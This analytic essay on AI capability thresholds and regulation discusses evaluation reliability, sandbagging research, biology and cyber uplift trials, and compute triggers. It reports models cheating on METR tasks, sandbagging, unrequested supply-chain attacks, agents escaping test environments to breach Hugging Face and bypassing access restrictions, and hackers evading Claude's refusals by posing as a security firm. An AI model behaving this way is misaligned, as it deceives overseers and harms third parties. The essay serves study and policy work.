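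ARC Prize's standard harness lets people compare models from different companies on equal terms, but an inability argument needs the highest score anyone could get, since attackers will choose whatever software works best. Mixing the two kinds of score can also make progress look faster than it is. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored with the standard harness. A regulator who used those figures to track progress towards a threshold would credit the model with a gain that came partly from the change of software.

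### Cheating, faulty tasks and tests that are too easy

A model can also complete a task in a way the testers didn't intend. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its set of software tasks to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same kind of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

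The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts. Counting them as failures, METR's usual practice, gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out is nearly seven working weeks. If a law had set a threshold at 50 hours, the first method would have put the model below it and the other two would have put it above.

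METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Its usual practice makes sense when testing whether a model can write a large program, because stealing the answer doesn't show that it can. But when testing whether a model can hack, finding a hole in the testers' software is evidence of the ability they are worried about.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be right, but it depended partly on evidence from the model's own developer.

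Some test tasks are impossible to solve. Wei and his co-authors removed 10 of the 100 high-school hacking challenges for this reason. A perfect hacker would have scored 90% on the full set. Broken tasks do less harm when developers set a threshold by having people take the same test, as in the cyber template, because the broken tasks lower the human scores too.

In a long test, a model can get stuck before it reaches the part that tests the ability in question. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, an AISI test network that focuses on industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that came first. AISI therefore cautioned that the failure didn't necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

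Other tests have become too easy. The longest task in one of AISI's hacking suites would take a person 12 hours, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on its longest tasks, even with a small budget. METR's suite has the same problem, since 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. A test like this can still prove that a model has an ability, but if the threshold were set at 40-hour tasks, the test couldn't distinguish a model that can manage 13-hour tasks from one that can manage 100-hour tasks.

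### Models that hold back

Apart from errors by testers or faults in their equipment, a test might miss an ability because the model sandbags, or does worse on purpose. Recognising the test would help it do so. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI staged a contest to see whether testers could catch a model underperforming. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do worse on some tests than they could. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which ones by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity.

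The second team classified only one of the five models correctly. It judged that all three honest models were underperforming and that one of the two underperforming models was honest. It said it was confident that this last model was the only one anyone should deploy. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

Training restored hidden abilities much better than it identified the models that had them. After training on a single correct answer from the relevant test, both underperforming models showed their full ability, though the team ran out of time to try this on one of them and the researchers did it after the contest. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, which made it hard to tell which models had been hiding abilities. That isn't very important for an inability argument, because a developer needs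 to know the highest score its model can reach, whatever the reason for the earlier, lower one.

There are two good reasons not to rely too heavily on this result. First, the researchers had built the underperformance into the models. Taylor and colleagues say that a model that reasoned about holding back might be easier to catch, or harder if it adapted to the testers' efforts. Second, training on examples from a different test didn't work, so testers need a correct answer to the task in question. They can write one for a school hacking challenge, but perhaps not for an attack that nobody has carried out.

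The planted ability may also have been too poorly hidden. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that when a planted ability is easy to bring out, finding it is stronger evidence that the ability was poorly hidden than that the method is good. The paper presents new models that resist both prompting and further training better than earlier ones did.

### What margins, training and comparisons can do

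The simplest remedy is a safety margin, which Davidson and his co-authors had suggested in 2023. AISI's results suggest how wide it might have to be. An increase from 2 hours to 14 is about 2.8 doublings, and AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could handle was doubling every 4.7 months. A small token budget alone could therefore hide about 13 months of progress.

It is better to remove an error like that than to add a margin for it. AISI now tests models with several budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative" budget, beyond which a model stops solving new tasks. A margin would then only need to cover the remaining errors. It can't reliably cover errors nobody has thought of, because nobody knows how large they are.

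Developers can also train a model to be as dangerous as possible before they test it. OpenAI did this before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing, and trained copies of the larger model to stop refusing requests and to excel at biology or hacking. The copies still did worse overall than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its "High" level in both fields. The biology copy was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill. An internal advisory group reviewed the work and agreed that the model did not reach "High", according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

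This is much stronger evidence than a failed test of the original model, because OpenAI knew more about improving its models than most attackers do. But it reflects the methods of 2025, and people will be able to apply the methods of 2028 to the published weights.

OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss added little to what was already available. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near its level. METR made a related argument about OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already assessed GPT-5 and considered the new model a low-risk, incremental improvement on it.

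Comparing two models' scores is useful because some errors affect both. A poor test harness, for example, probably lowers both scores. Other errors don't cancel out. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models tend to gain more from a large token budget, so two models that score the same with a small budget could differ a lot with a large one. Comparisons are also of little use for the most capable model yet built.

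### Standards for testers and their access

An outside tester has less reason than the developer to accept a convenient low score, but needs enough access to the model to get a higher one. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version with fewer restrictions, the model's raw reasoning, and information about incidents inside the company. METR's list of what it received doesn't include permission to train the model. Training was the only method that consistently restored the hidden abilities in Taylor and his co-authors' contest.

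METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its report. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

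Testing a finished model also can't answer some questions. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed the model's cheating and reported it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might be more worried, because training could have made the model better at avoiding detection. Testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell whether the model was misbehaving less or only being caught less.

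McFadyen and her co-authors propose that evaluators publish scores for a range of token budgets, describe how they ran each test, and compare models only on equal budgets. AISI also wants evaluators to disclose any limits on time, spending and the number of steps. These reporting standards would let a reader tell whether a low score reflects the limits of the model or of the test. A law that accepted inability arguments could require these standards, and could also give testers the right to train the model and to publish their conclusions.

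### What would settle the matter

Measuring how often testers miss an ability requires hiding known abilities in models and counting how many the testers find. Taylor and his co-authors ran a small contest of this kind. A larger trial would need many hidden abilities, because a method that finds two out of two could still have a true miss rate as high as 78%, by the same statistics that apply to a run of failed attacks. The method would have to find about 60 out of 60 to lower that bound to 5%. The organisers would also have to make the abilities hard to bring out and prove that they were still there, since training a model to hide a skill can destroy it.

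Even a large trial can't measure how often testers overlook an ability that needs a technique nobody has invented, because people can plant only abilities that they know how to bring out. To measure that, researchers would have to go back to old models and compare each one's score before release with the best score anyone has got from it since. The differences would show how wide the safety margins should have been.

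Until such figures exist, the reliability of an inability argument depends on how thorough the tests were and how far the model is from the threshold. In the cyber template example, a score of 3 out of 40 seemed comfortably below the threshold of 14. Further training nearly quadrupled the small model's score in *Cyber-Zero*, and a similar gain would raise the score in the template from 3 to about 12. The sixfold gain in AISI's illustration of larger budgets would raise it from 3 to 18, above the threshold. These estimates are crude, but they suggest that a regulator should accept the score of 3 only if the testers had already trained the model for the task and given it a large budget.

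## Whether measured capability predicts harm

A capability rule assumes that a model's test score is a good guide to damage in the world, which is what a regulator cares about. Even if testers train the model for the task, give it a large budget and produce a score that everyone trusts, the score still measures success at a test.

A model that scores high on a test can lead to disaster only if the ability also works outside the test. Someone who wants to cause harm must get hold of the model, get past its safeguards and use it well. They also need whatever the model can't supply, such as money or materials, and the target's defences have to fail. Raman and colleagues call capability an "(imperfect) proxy for risk". How well it predicts risk depends partly on which step of the attack the test measures.

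Suppose, with invented figures, that a group trying to make a pathogen has a 60% chance of working out a sound plan, a 20% chance of carrying it out in the laboratory, and a 50% chance of getting the materials unnoticed. Its overall chance is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 6%. A model that guaranteed a sound plan would raise this to 10%, even if it far outscored human experts on a written test. A model that tripled the group's chance of success in the laboratory would raise it to 18%.

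### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the laboratory step directly. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to work on tasks that resemble rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants received goals but no instructions on how to reach them, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

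The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed them.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the group that had them, 69% succeeded at growing cells, about six days sooner than the 55% who succeeded in the internet group. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Since so few people finished everything, Hong and colleagues afterwards combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that success at a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with AI, but the uncertainty range runs from a small disadvantage to more than a doubling.

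Written and computer-based tests had suggested a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest.

| Work | Success with AI, relative to the internet alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Written and computer-based problems | 4.16 times | 2.63 to 6.87 |
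| All three core laboratory tasks, as observed | 0.79 times | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| A typical laboratory task, as modelled | 1.42 times | 0.74 to 2.62 |

Some of the difference arises because people don't get the best out of a model. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who were using them. On a test of virology troubleshooting, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The novices had older models, so the gap between the last two figures exaggerates how much performance was lost because novices were using the models. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading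 about it.

### What the null result leaves open

The trial is good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect" in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

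Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. The trial's participants could use Opus 4 without those filters, and few of them made much progress. This suggests that Anthropic applied the safeguards before they were needed, but the result would not have let it rule out serious help with biological weapons, because the interval reaches 2.62.

Later models may do better because bad advice caused some of the failures. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' notebooks and conversations for the DNA task. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 were using a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve people assembled the DNA correctly, which is 41% of those 29 but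 only 21% of the 56, so the original count made failures at the bench look more common than they were.

If all 60 people who requested materials had received sound advice and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. This estimate is generous because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better.

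Researchers disagree about how much the remaining obstacle matters. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that beginners can learn basic techniques such as sterile work within weeks, and that the simplest route to misuse needs nothing harder. Diagnosing an unfamiliar failure, though, takes years to learn. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the internet group grew cells, a task the organisers had expected to be difficult. But only 9 of 153 people finished all three core tasks, even with a fully equipped laboratory and the materials already paid for. A real attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials, then join the steps together.

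Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a test on 100 sets of raw experimental data, which is closer to real work than an exam question but still doesn't involve novices doing lab work. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in existing biology tests no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in hard tasks "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks". Those tasks may be relevant to such risks, but higher scores on them don't test whether they are.

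The trial also provides little evidence about skilled attackers. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", although it judged the model to be below CB-2. This is compatible with the trial's results, because a trained biologist can recognise the kind of wrong answer that misled the novices.

### From laboratory skill to an outbreak

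Even a trial that found a large effect would not show how many more outbreaks to expect, and the only figures on this are forecasts. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. They asked how likely it was that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after respondents learned the trial's result.

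They also asked about hypothetical future trials. The median risk was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. Each extra percentage point of success added about 0.02 percentage points of risk. Extending this line to a trial in which no novice succeeded gives a risk of around 0.2%, presumably because laboratory accidents and trained biologists would still pose a risk.

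These numbers are the closest available estimate of how much a measured ability adds to the risk of catastrophe, but they are weak evidence. The respondents had expected 27% of the AI group to finish, about five times the actual share, and the virologists' forecasts were the least accurate. The middle half of the first-round answers about the outbreak ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. Answers became much closer after respondents saw the trial's result and each other's forecasts, but that agreement doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate.

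### Attacks on test networks

Cyber tests can be more realistic, because a copy of a computer network behaves much like the original. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, an industrial network test that the earlier version had failed to finish, in 3 of 10.

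The success rates are imprecise because there were so few attempts. On The Last Ones, the 95% interval is about 7% to 65% for the earlier version and 26% to 88% for the later one, so the improvement on that test could be due to chance. The first completion of Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the later version is better.

The larger problem is that the tests leave out obstacles a real attacker would face. The model starts with access to the network. No staff watch for intruders, the networks have little of the detection software that companies use, and the model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks, but says it can't be sure about well-defended ones.

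A rough calculation shows how much detection could matter. Suppose a model would succeed in 60% of attempts on an undefended network of 32 steps, and that defenders have a 5% chance of noticing and stopping it at each step. The chance of getting through all 32 steps without being stopped is 0.95^32, or about 19%, so the model's success rate falls to about 12%. With a 10% chance of detection at each step, it falls to about 2%. Those odds would discourage a hacker who wants to break into one particular hospital, but a criminal who can attack any thousand companies would still break into about 20 of them at the 2% rate.

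### Attacks on real software

Some of the latest evidence directly demonstrates the ability to attack hardened software, without relying on simulated networks. OpenAI based its "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra partly on a complete attack on a web browser, which escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

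*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in real products, including widely used software and mobile systems, while attempting the company's challenges. Yet it failed most of the medium and hard challenges and every one in the top category, "Elite". Those failures matter more to an attacker who must break into a specific system than to one who can choose among many targets and needs only some attacks to work.

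In another AISI test, Astra attacked targets that nobody had asked it to attack. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes attempts to slip harmful code into software that many other programs use, sometimes using fake identities. According to TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's cyber filters were off, and all the targets were simulated.

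That result reflects both what the model can do and what it is inclined to do. GPT-5.6 Sol may have attacked less often because it was less able to, or because it was less inclined to go beyond its task. When a model acts on its own, its inclination takes the place of an attacker's motive, and a test of hacking ability doesn't measure that inclination. The setting also matters, since OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive actions in web-browsing and office work.

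### Documented misuse

There is also direct evidence that attackers use these abilities. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work. The hackers got around the model's refusals by posing as a security firm and splitting the operation into tasks that looked innocent. The model also made things up, including login details that didn't work, so people had to check its results. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face during a test, so models can break into real networks even when nobody intends an attack.

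The espionage campaign is mixed evidence for capability thresholds. It shows that a model's ability to hack carries over into real intrusions, but it took place months before OpenAI first treated any model as "High" in cyber, so the damage began below the level of ability that OpenAI had chosen as serious. State hackers already know how to break into networks, and the model did some of that work for them at low cost. Thresholds based on whether a model makes an attacker more skilled are badly suited to finding this kind of harm, as Goemans and colleagues had acknowledged.

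Anthropic's account doesn't establish how many of those organisations the hackers would have broken into without Claude, so how much harm the model added is unknown.

Scores and public alarm also don't always match. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 was on a par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. AISI's results support this for the earlier version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as did GPT-5.5. If models with the same scores were followed by very different amounts of damage, the difference would have to come from who could use the models, the models' safeguards and the targets' defences.

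### Harm beyond what existing tools allow

A model's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what people could do without it. Raman and colleagues recommend judging whether an increase in risk is minimal or substantial against a suitable base case. The choice of base case can greatly change the answer.

Suppose 100 groups a year try to shut down a water company. With ordinary hacking tools, 2 would succeed. With the best model that anyone can download, 4 would, and with a new model that has no safeguards, 7 would. The new model adds 5 successful attacks a year compared with a world without AI, and 3 compared with the downloadable model.

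If safeguards keep nine in ten groups from using the new model, it adds 0.3 attacks a year. If water companies also repair their systems so that every method works half as often, the model adds 0.15. Its score is the same in all these cases, but its marginal risk ranges from 0.15 to 5 attacks a year.

A threshold that was sensible when a legislature set it can become too strict or too lax even if the tests stay the same. Better defences make a given score less dangerous. An equally able open-weight model also lowers the marginal risk of the next release, but only because attackers already have the ability. Fixed baselines, like those in some developers' thresholds, track the total danger, but to decide whether blocking a particular model would prevent any harm, a regulator needs to compare it with what is already available.

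### Where the link is shown and where it is assumed

The evidence that capability scores predict harm is strongest for attacks on weakly defended computer networks. Models succeed in simulated attacks on such networks and find flaws in real software, and hackers have used a weaker model to break into real organisations. For well-defended networks, the evidence covers only parts of an attack, such as a working browser exploit. Nobody has yet shown that a model can build on these to cause a prolonged power grid failure or the $500 million of damage that California's first bill specified.

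In biology, test scores are a weak guide to laboratory performance. A fourfold gain on written problems shrank in the laboratory to somewhere between no gain and slightly more than a doubling. People who expect the models of 2026 to help substantially can cite transcripts, expert opinion and better test scores, but no laboratory result. The only evidence on whether a novice's skill would lead to an outbreak comes from forecasts. Developers nevertheless adopted their strictest safeguards first in biology, because a pandemic could kill far more people than most cyber-attacks and nobody can recall a released pathogen. Those stakes are a defensible reason to act on weaker evidence, but they don't make the scores more predictive.

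### What would settle it

More laboratory trials would help most. In an article for METR (2026), one of the organisers of the 2025 trial proposes running them about every six months, so that developers can check whether the quick tests they use for each release are still informative. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a leading biology benchmark. Skilled staff were harder to find than funding. Trials can also lag behind model releases, as four new frontier models came out while the participants were still working.

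A repeat should include roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as in 2025, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the internet group's 6.6% success rate. Measuring how far each person gets, as well as who finishes, would reveal smaller effects with fewer people. Trials with experts are more urgent for CB-2 and similar thresholds but harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed measure of success for a weapon that doesn't exist yet.

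For cyber-attacks, AISI is building networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to intruders. Regulators could also test whether scores predict real damage, in a way that would be unthinkable for pandemics. Before a broad release, an agency could use the model's scores and safeguards to forecast how many additional break-ins a certain kind of organisation would suffer over the next six months, publish the forecast, and then count how many occurred. It would need incident reports that record which tools the attackers used and, for comparison, data from similar organisations that had already repaired their systems. Checking several such forecasts against events would show whether a five-point rise in a score means more damage.

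For biology, METR's article recommends that companies build safeguards before a trial finds an urgent need for them, and accepts a few months of somewhat higher risk between trials if misuse is unlikely. That works for a model whose developer can still tighten its safeguards. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights would need the trial result before releasing them.

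## What should trigger the rule, and at which stage

Direct tests of what the finished model can do, such as laboratory trials, can't be run before training, so a legislature can't make permission to train depend on their results. Officials would have to rely on something they can know in advance, such as the planned computation or a forecast from weaker models, or on tests of the unfinished model during training.

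Tests during training come closest to measuring capability, but a dangerous ability can appear between tests. Suppose a run lasts 100 days and uses computation at a steady rate. If the developer tests the model each time total computation doubles, the last two tests fall on days 50 and 100. Testing every ten days would shorten the gap, but a thorough test takes time because testers may have to train a copy of the model for the task and give it a large computing budget. A developer could run quick tests every ten days and thorough ones only when the quick scores start to rise.

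### Comparing the triggers

A trigger for an early rule should be easy to know before training, easy to check, hard to evade and closely related to how dangerous the model is. No single measure does well on all four criteria.

| Trigger | Known before training? | Cheap to check? | Hard to evade? | Related to danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Yes, from the developer's plans | Yes | Partly, because some techniques save computation | Roughly, and less closely each year |
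| Measured capability | No | No, because good tests are slow and need access | Partly, because a developer can test badly | More closely, especially for hacking |
| Company revenue or spending | Yes | Yes, from accounts | Mostly | Weakly |
| Computation first, then capability tests | Yes, for the first step | Fairly, because fewer models need tests | No harder than computation alone | Closely, for models that reach the tests |

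A company's finances are the worst indicator of what any particular model can do, and revenue is especially misleading for new companies. A start-up that had raised $3 billion and spent it all on training, but had nothing to sell yet, would be exempt from the heavier duties in California's SB 53 and from both audit requirements in the FRONTIER Act, because these apply only above a minimum revenue. The spending trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer would cover it.

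### Computation as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that training computation is the best first filter available. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the computation used to train a model and how well it predicts text, and models that predict text better tend to be more capable. A company can calculate the amount of computation cheaply and estimate it before training starts. Using more computation also costs more, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

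Outsiders such as cloud providers can check how much computation went into training a model without learning the developer's secrets. An Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. Reaching 10²⁵ operations would take about 5,300 of these chips running at full speed for ten weeks, and a company renting them out would almost certainly notice.

Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, also favour using compute as a filter. They suggest that a judge could also treat a very large training run as a sign that the developer should have foreseen harm.

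Neither paper would use computation to determine which safeguards a model needs. Heim and Koessler would also use it to require developers to spend enough on studying the risks, and they would let developers drop any early precautions that tests show to be unnecessary.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker objected in 2024 that many techniques make a model much better without adding to its training computation, so a compute threshold doesn't account for them. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter added that a threshold encourages developers to stay under it without making their models any less dangerous. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of the threshold, which is to select models for closer scrutiny. Their reply works well for harmless models above the threshold, which at worst undergo some unnecessary testing, but poorly for dangerous models below it, which nobody has to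 test.

### How fast the line erodes

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train when the EU adopted its threshold would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later and 1.2 × 10²³ after four, so the EU's presumption would no longer cover it. The same improvement would weaken the 10²⁶ threshold in the American state laws. In just over two years, a developer could produce with 10²⁵ operations what once took 10²⁶. The true rate of improvement is uncertain, but even at twofold a year, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations would take 2.5 × 10²⁴ after two years.

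Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs has meanwhile grown about fourfold a year since 2010. A fixed compute threshold therefore covers more models each year, including some whose abilities have become common, while smaller developers' models stay below it despite having abilities that only the leading companies' models used to have.

Whether legislators should lower or raise the compute threshold depends on what they fear. If they fear a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a known weapon, they have to lower the threshold as developers need less compute to reach that ability, and it will eventually cover start-ups and university laboratories. Legislators who fear whatever the most capable models will do next should instead raise it as the largest training runs grow, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes for long. Heim and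 Koessler add that experience might show models near the threshold to be fairly harmless, which would also be a reason to raise it.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, report that around 20 models appeared to exceed 10²⁵ operations at the end of December 2024, and that none was known to exceed 10²⁶. Several models have probably passed 10²⁶ in the two years since. A developer that used 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024 and followed the trend of fourfold annual growth would have reached 8 × 10²⁶ by the end of 2026. Developers seldom publish their figures, so any such count depends on estimates.

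The United States also briefly had a federal threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to report on models whose training used, or would use, more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a few weeks after the count that found no model above the threshold.

### Techniques that save computation

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using an older model to help train a new one can reduce the computation needed by a factor of up to about ten. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and uses it to train a second one that would have taken 5 × 10²⁵ from scratch. At the largest saving, the second model takes only 5 × 10²⁴. Both models are below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, although the second is as good as one trained from scratch with five times that amount. Pistillo and Villalobos propose that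 regulators take this saving into account.

They estimate that another technique, training a small model and then enlarging it, saves between 20% and 76% of training compute. Even at the smallest saving, a model that would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train from scratch would need 9.6 × 10²⁴, just under the 10²⁵ threshold.

Laws also have to say which training computation counts. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of data, because later training usually added about 1% to the computation and rarely more than 14%. That reasoning looks dated for developers that rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training process rewards its successes. By August 2026 OpenAI considered a single reinforcement-learning run important enough to announce that it was holding the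 run back.

The explanatory text of the EU's Act counts later training as well. If a developer used 9 × 10²⁴ operations for pre-training and 2 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ would put the model above the EU's threshold, though it would stay below under Heim and Koessler's method. Pistillo and Villalobos suggested that the United States count later training once it exceeds 15% of the original computation, and in this example it is 22%.

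Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to say when training begins. OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, but it hopes to train later GPT-6 models from the same base, according to a news report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A rule applied only before pre-training would have to cover all of those models, though their abilities would depend largely on training that nobody had planned yet.

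Developers and users can also use more computation when a model runs. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times the most economical amount can usually make up for about 100 times less training computation. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations might then match one trained with 10²⁶, at a much higher price per answer. A company couldn't afford this for millions of customers, but an attacker with one valuable target might be able to, as with the larger token budgets in AISI's tests.

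Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators consider the computation used to run a model when they apply a threshold. But the developer of an open-weight model can't know how much computation other people will use to run it.

### A measure based on prediction

OpenAI has proposed a trigger that would account for better algorithms. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability level. They would base the levels on perplexity and other evaluations.

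Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower scores are better. A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. A more efficient training method lowers perplexity without using more computation, so a perplexity threshold should become outdated more slowly than a compute threshold. A developer could also use scaling laws to forecast the score before training.

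OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published scores for its own models, but they come from internal code and outsiders can't verify them. A company could use perplexity to track its own progress, but a regulator that has to treat companies equally can't yet rely on it.

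InfoCom also reports that OpenAI's criteria for crossing the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve. That condition concerns safeguards, so perplexity would determine only when developers have to meet it.

### Joining triggers together

The final text of California's SB 1047 covered a model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Requiring both narrows the law as computing gets cheaper, because a model can pass the first threshold but not the second. The EU lets the Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ operations if it is as capable as those above. This could cover a small, efficient model if the Commission learns of it.

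Heim and Koessler suggest adding capability tests to identify the most capable models, or user counts to identify the most widely used ones. Users can't be counted before release, so user counts can only trigger duties that apply after release.

A low threshold is acceptable if crossing it leads only to a notice and some inexpensive tests, but it becomes harder to justify as the consequences get more severe. If crossing it meant a ban on training, a legislature would be basing its harshest measure on its least reliable evidence. Letting a regulator designate models as well is useful because a threshold low enough to cover every efficient model would also cover many harmless ones.

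### Harm during training and testing

Several serious accidents in 2026 happened while developers were training or testing their models. In July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. According to McKee's *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a UN-mandated panel called the escape an early warning of one way people could lose control of AI. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations.

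OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave staff limited access to a model built to work alone for long periods and found failures that its earlier tests had missed. In one internal evaluation, the model got around restrictions on outside access and posted its results on a public website, despite instructions to share them only within the company. OpenAI withdrew staff access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access.

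In a training accident in September, an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The company then paused training of its most capable models.

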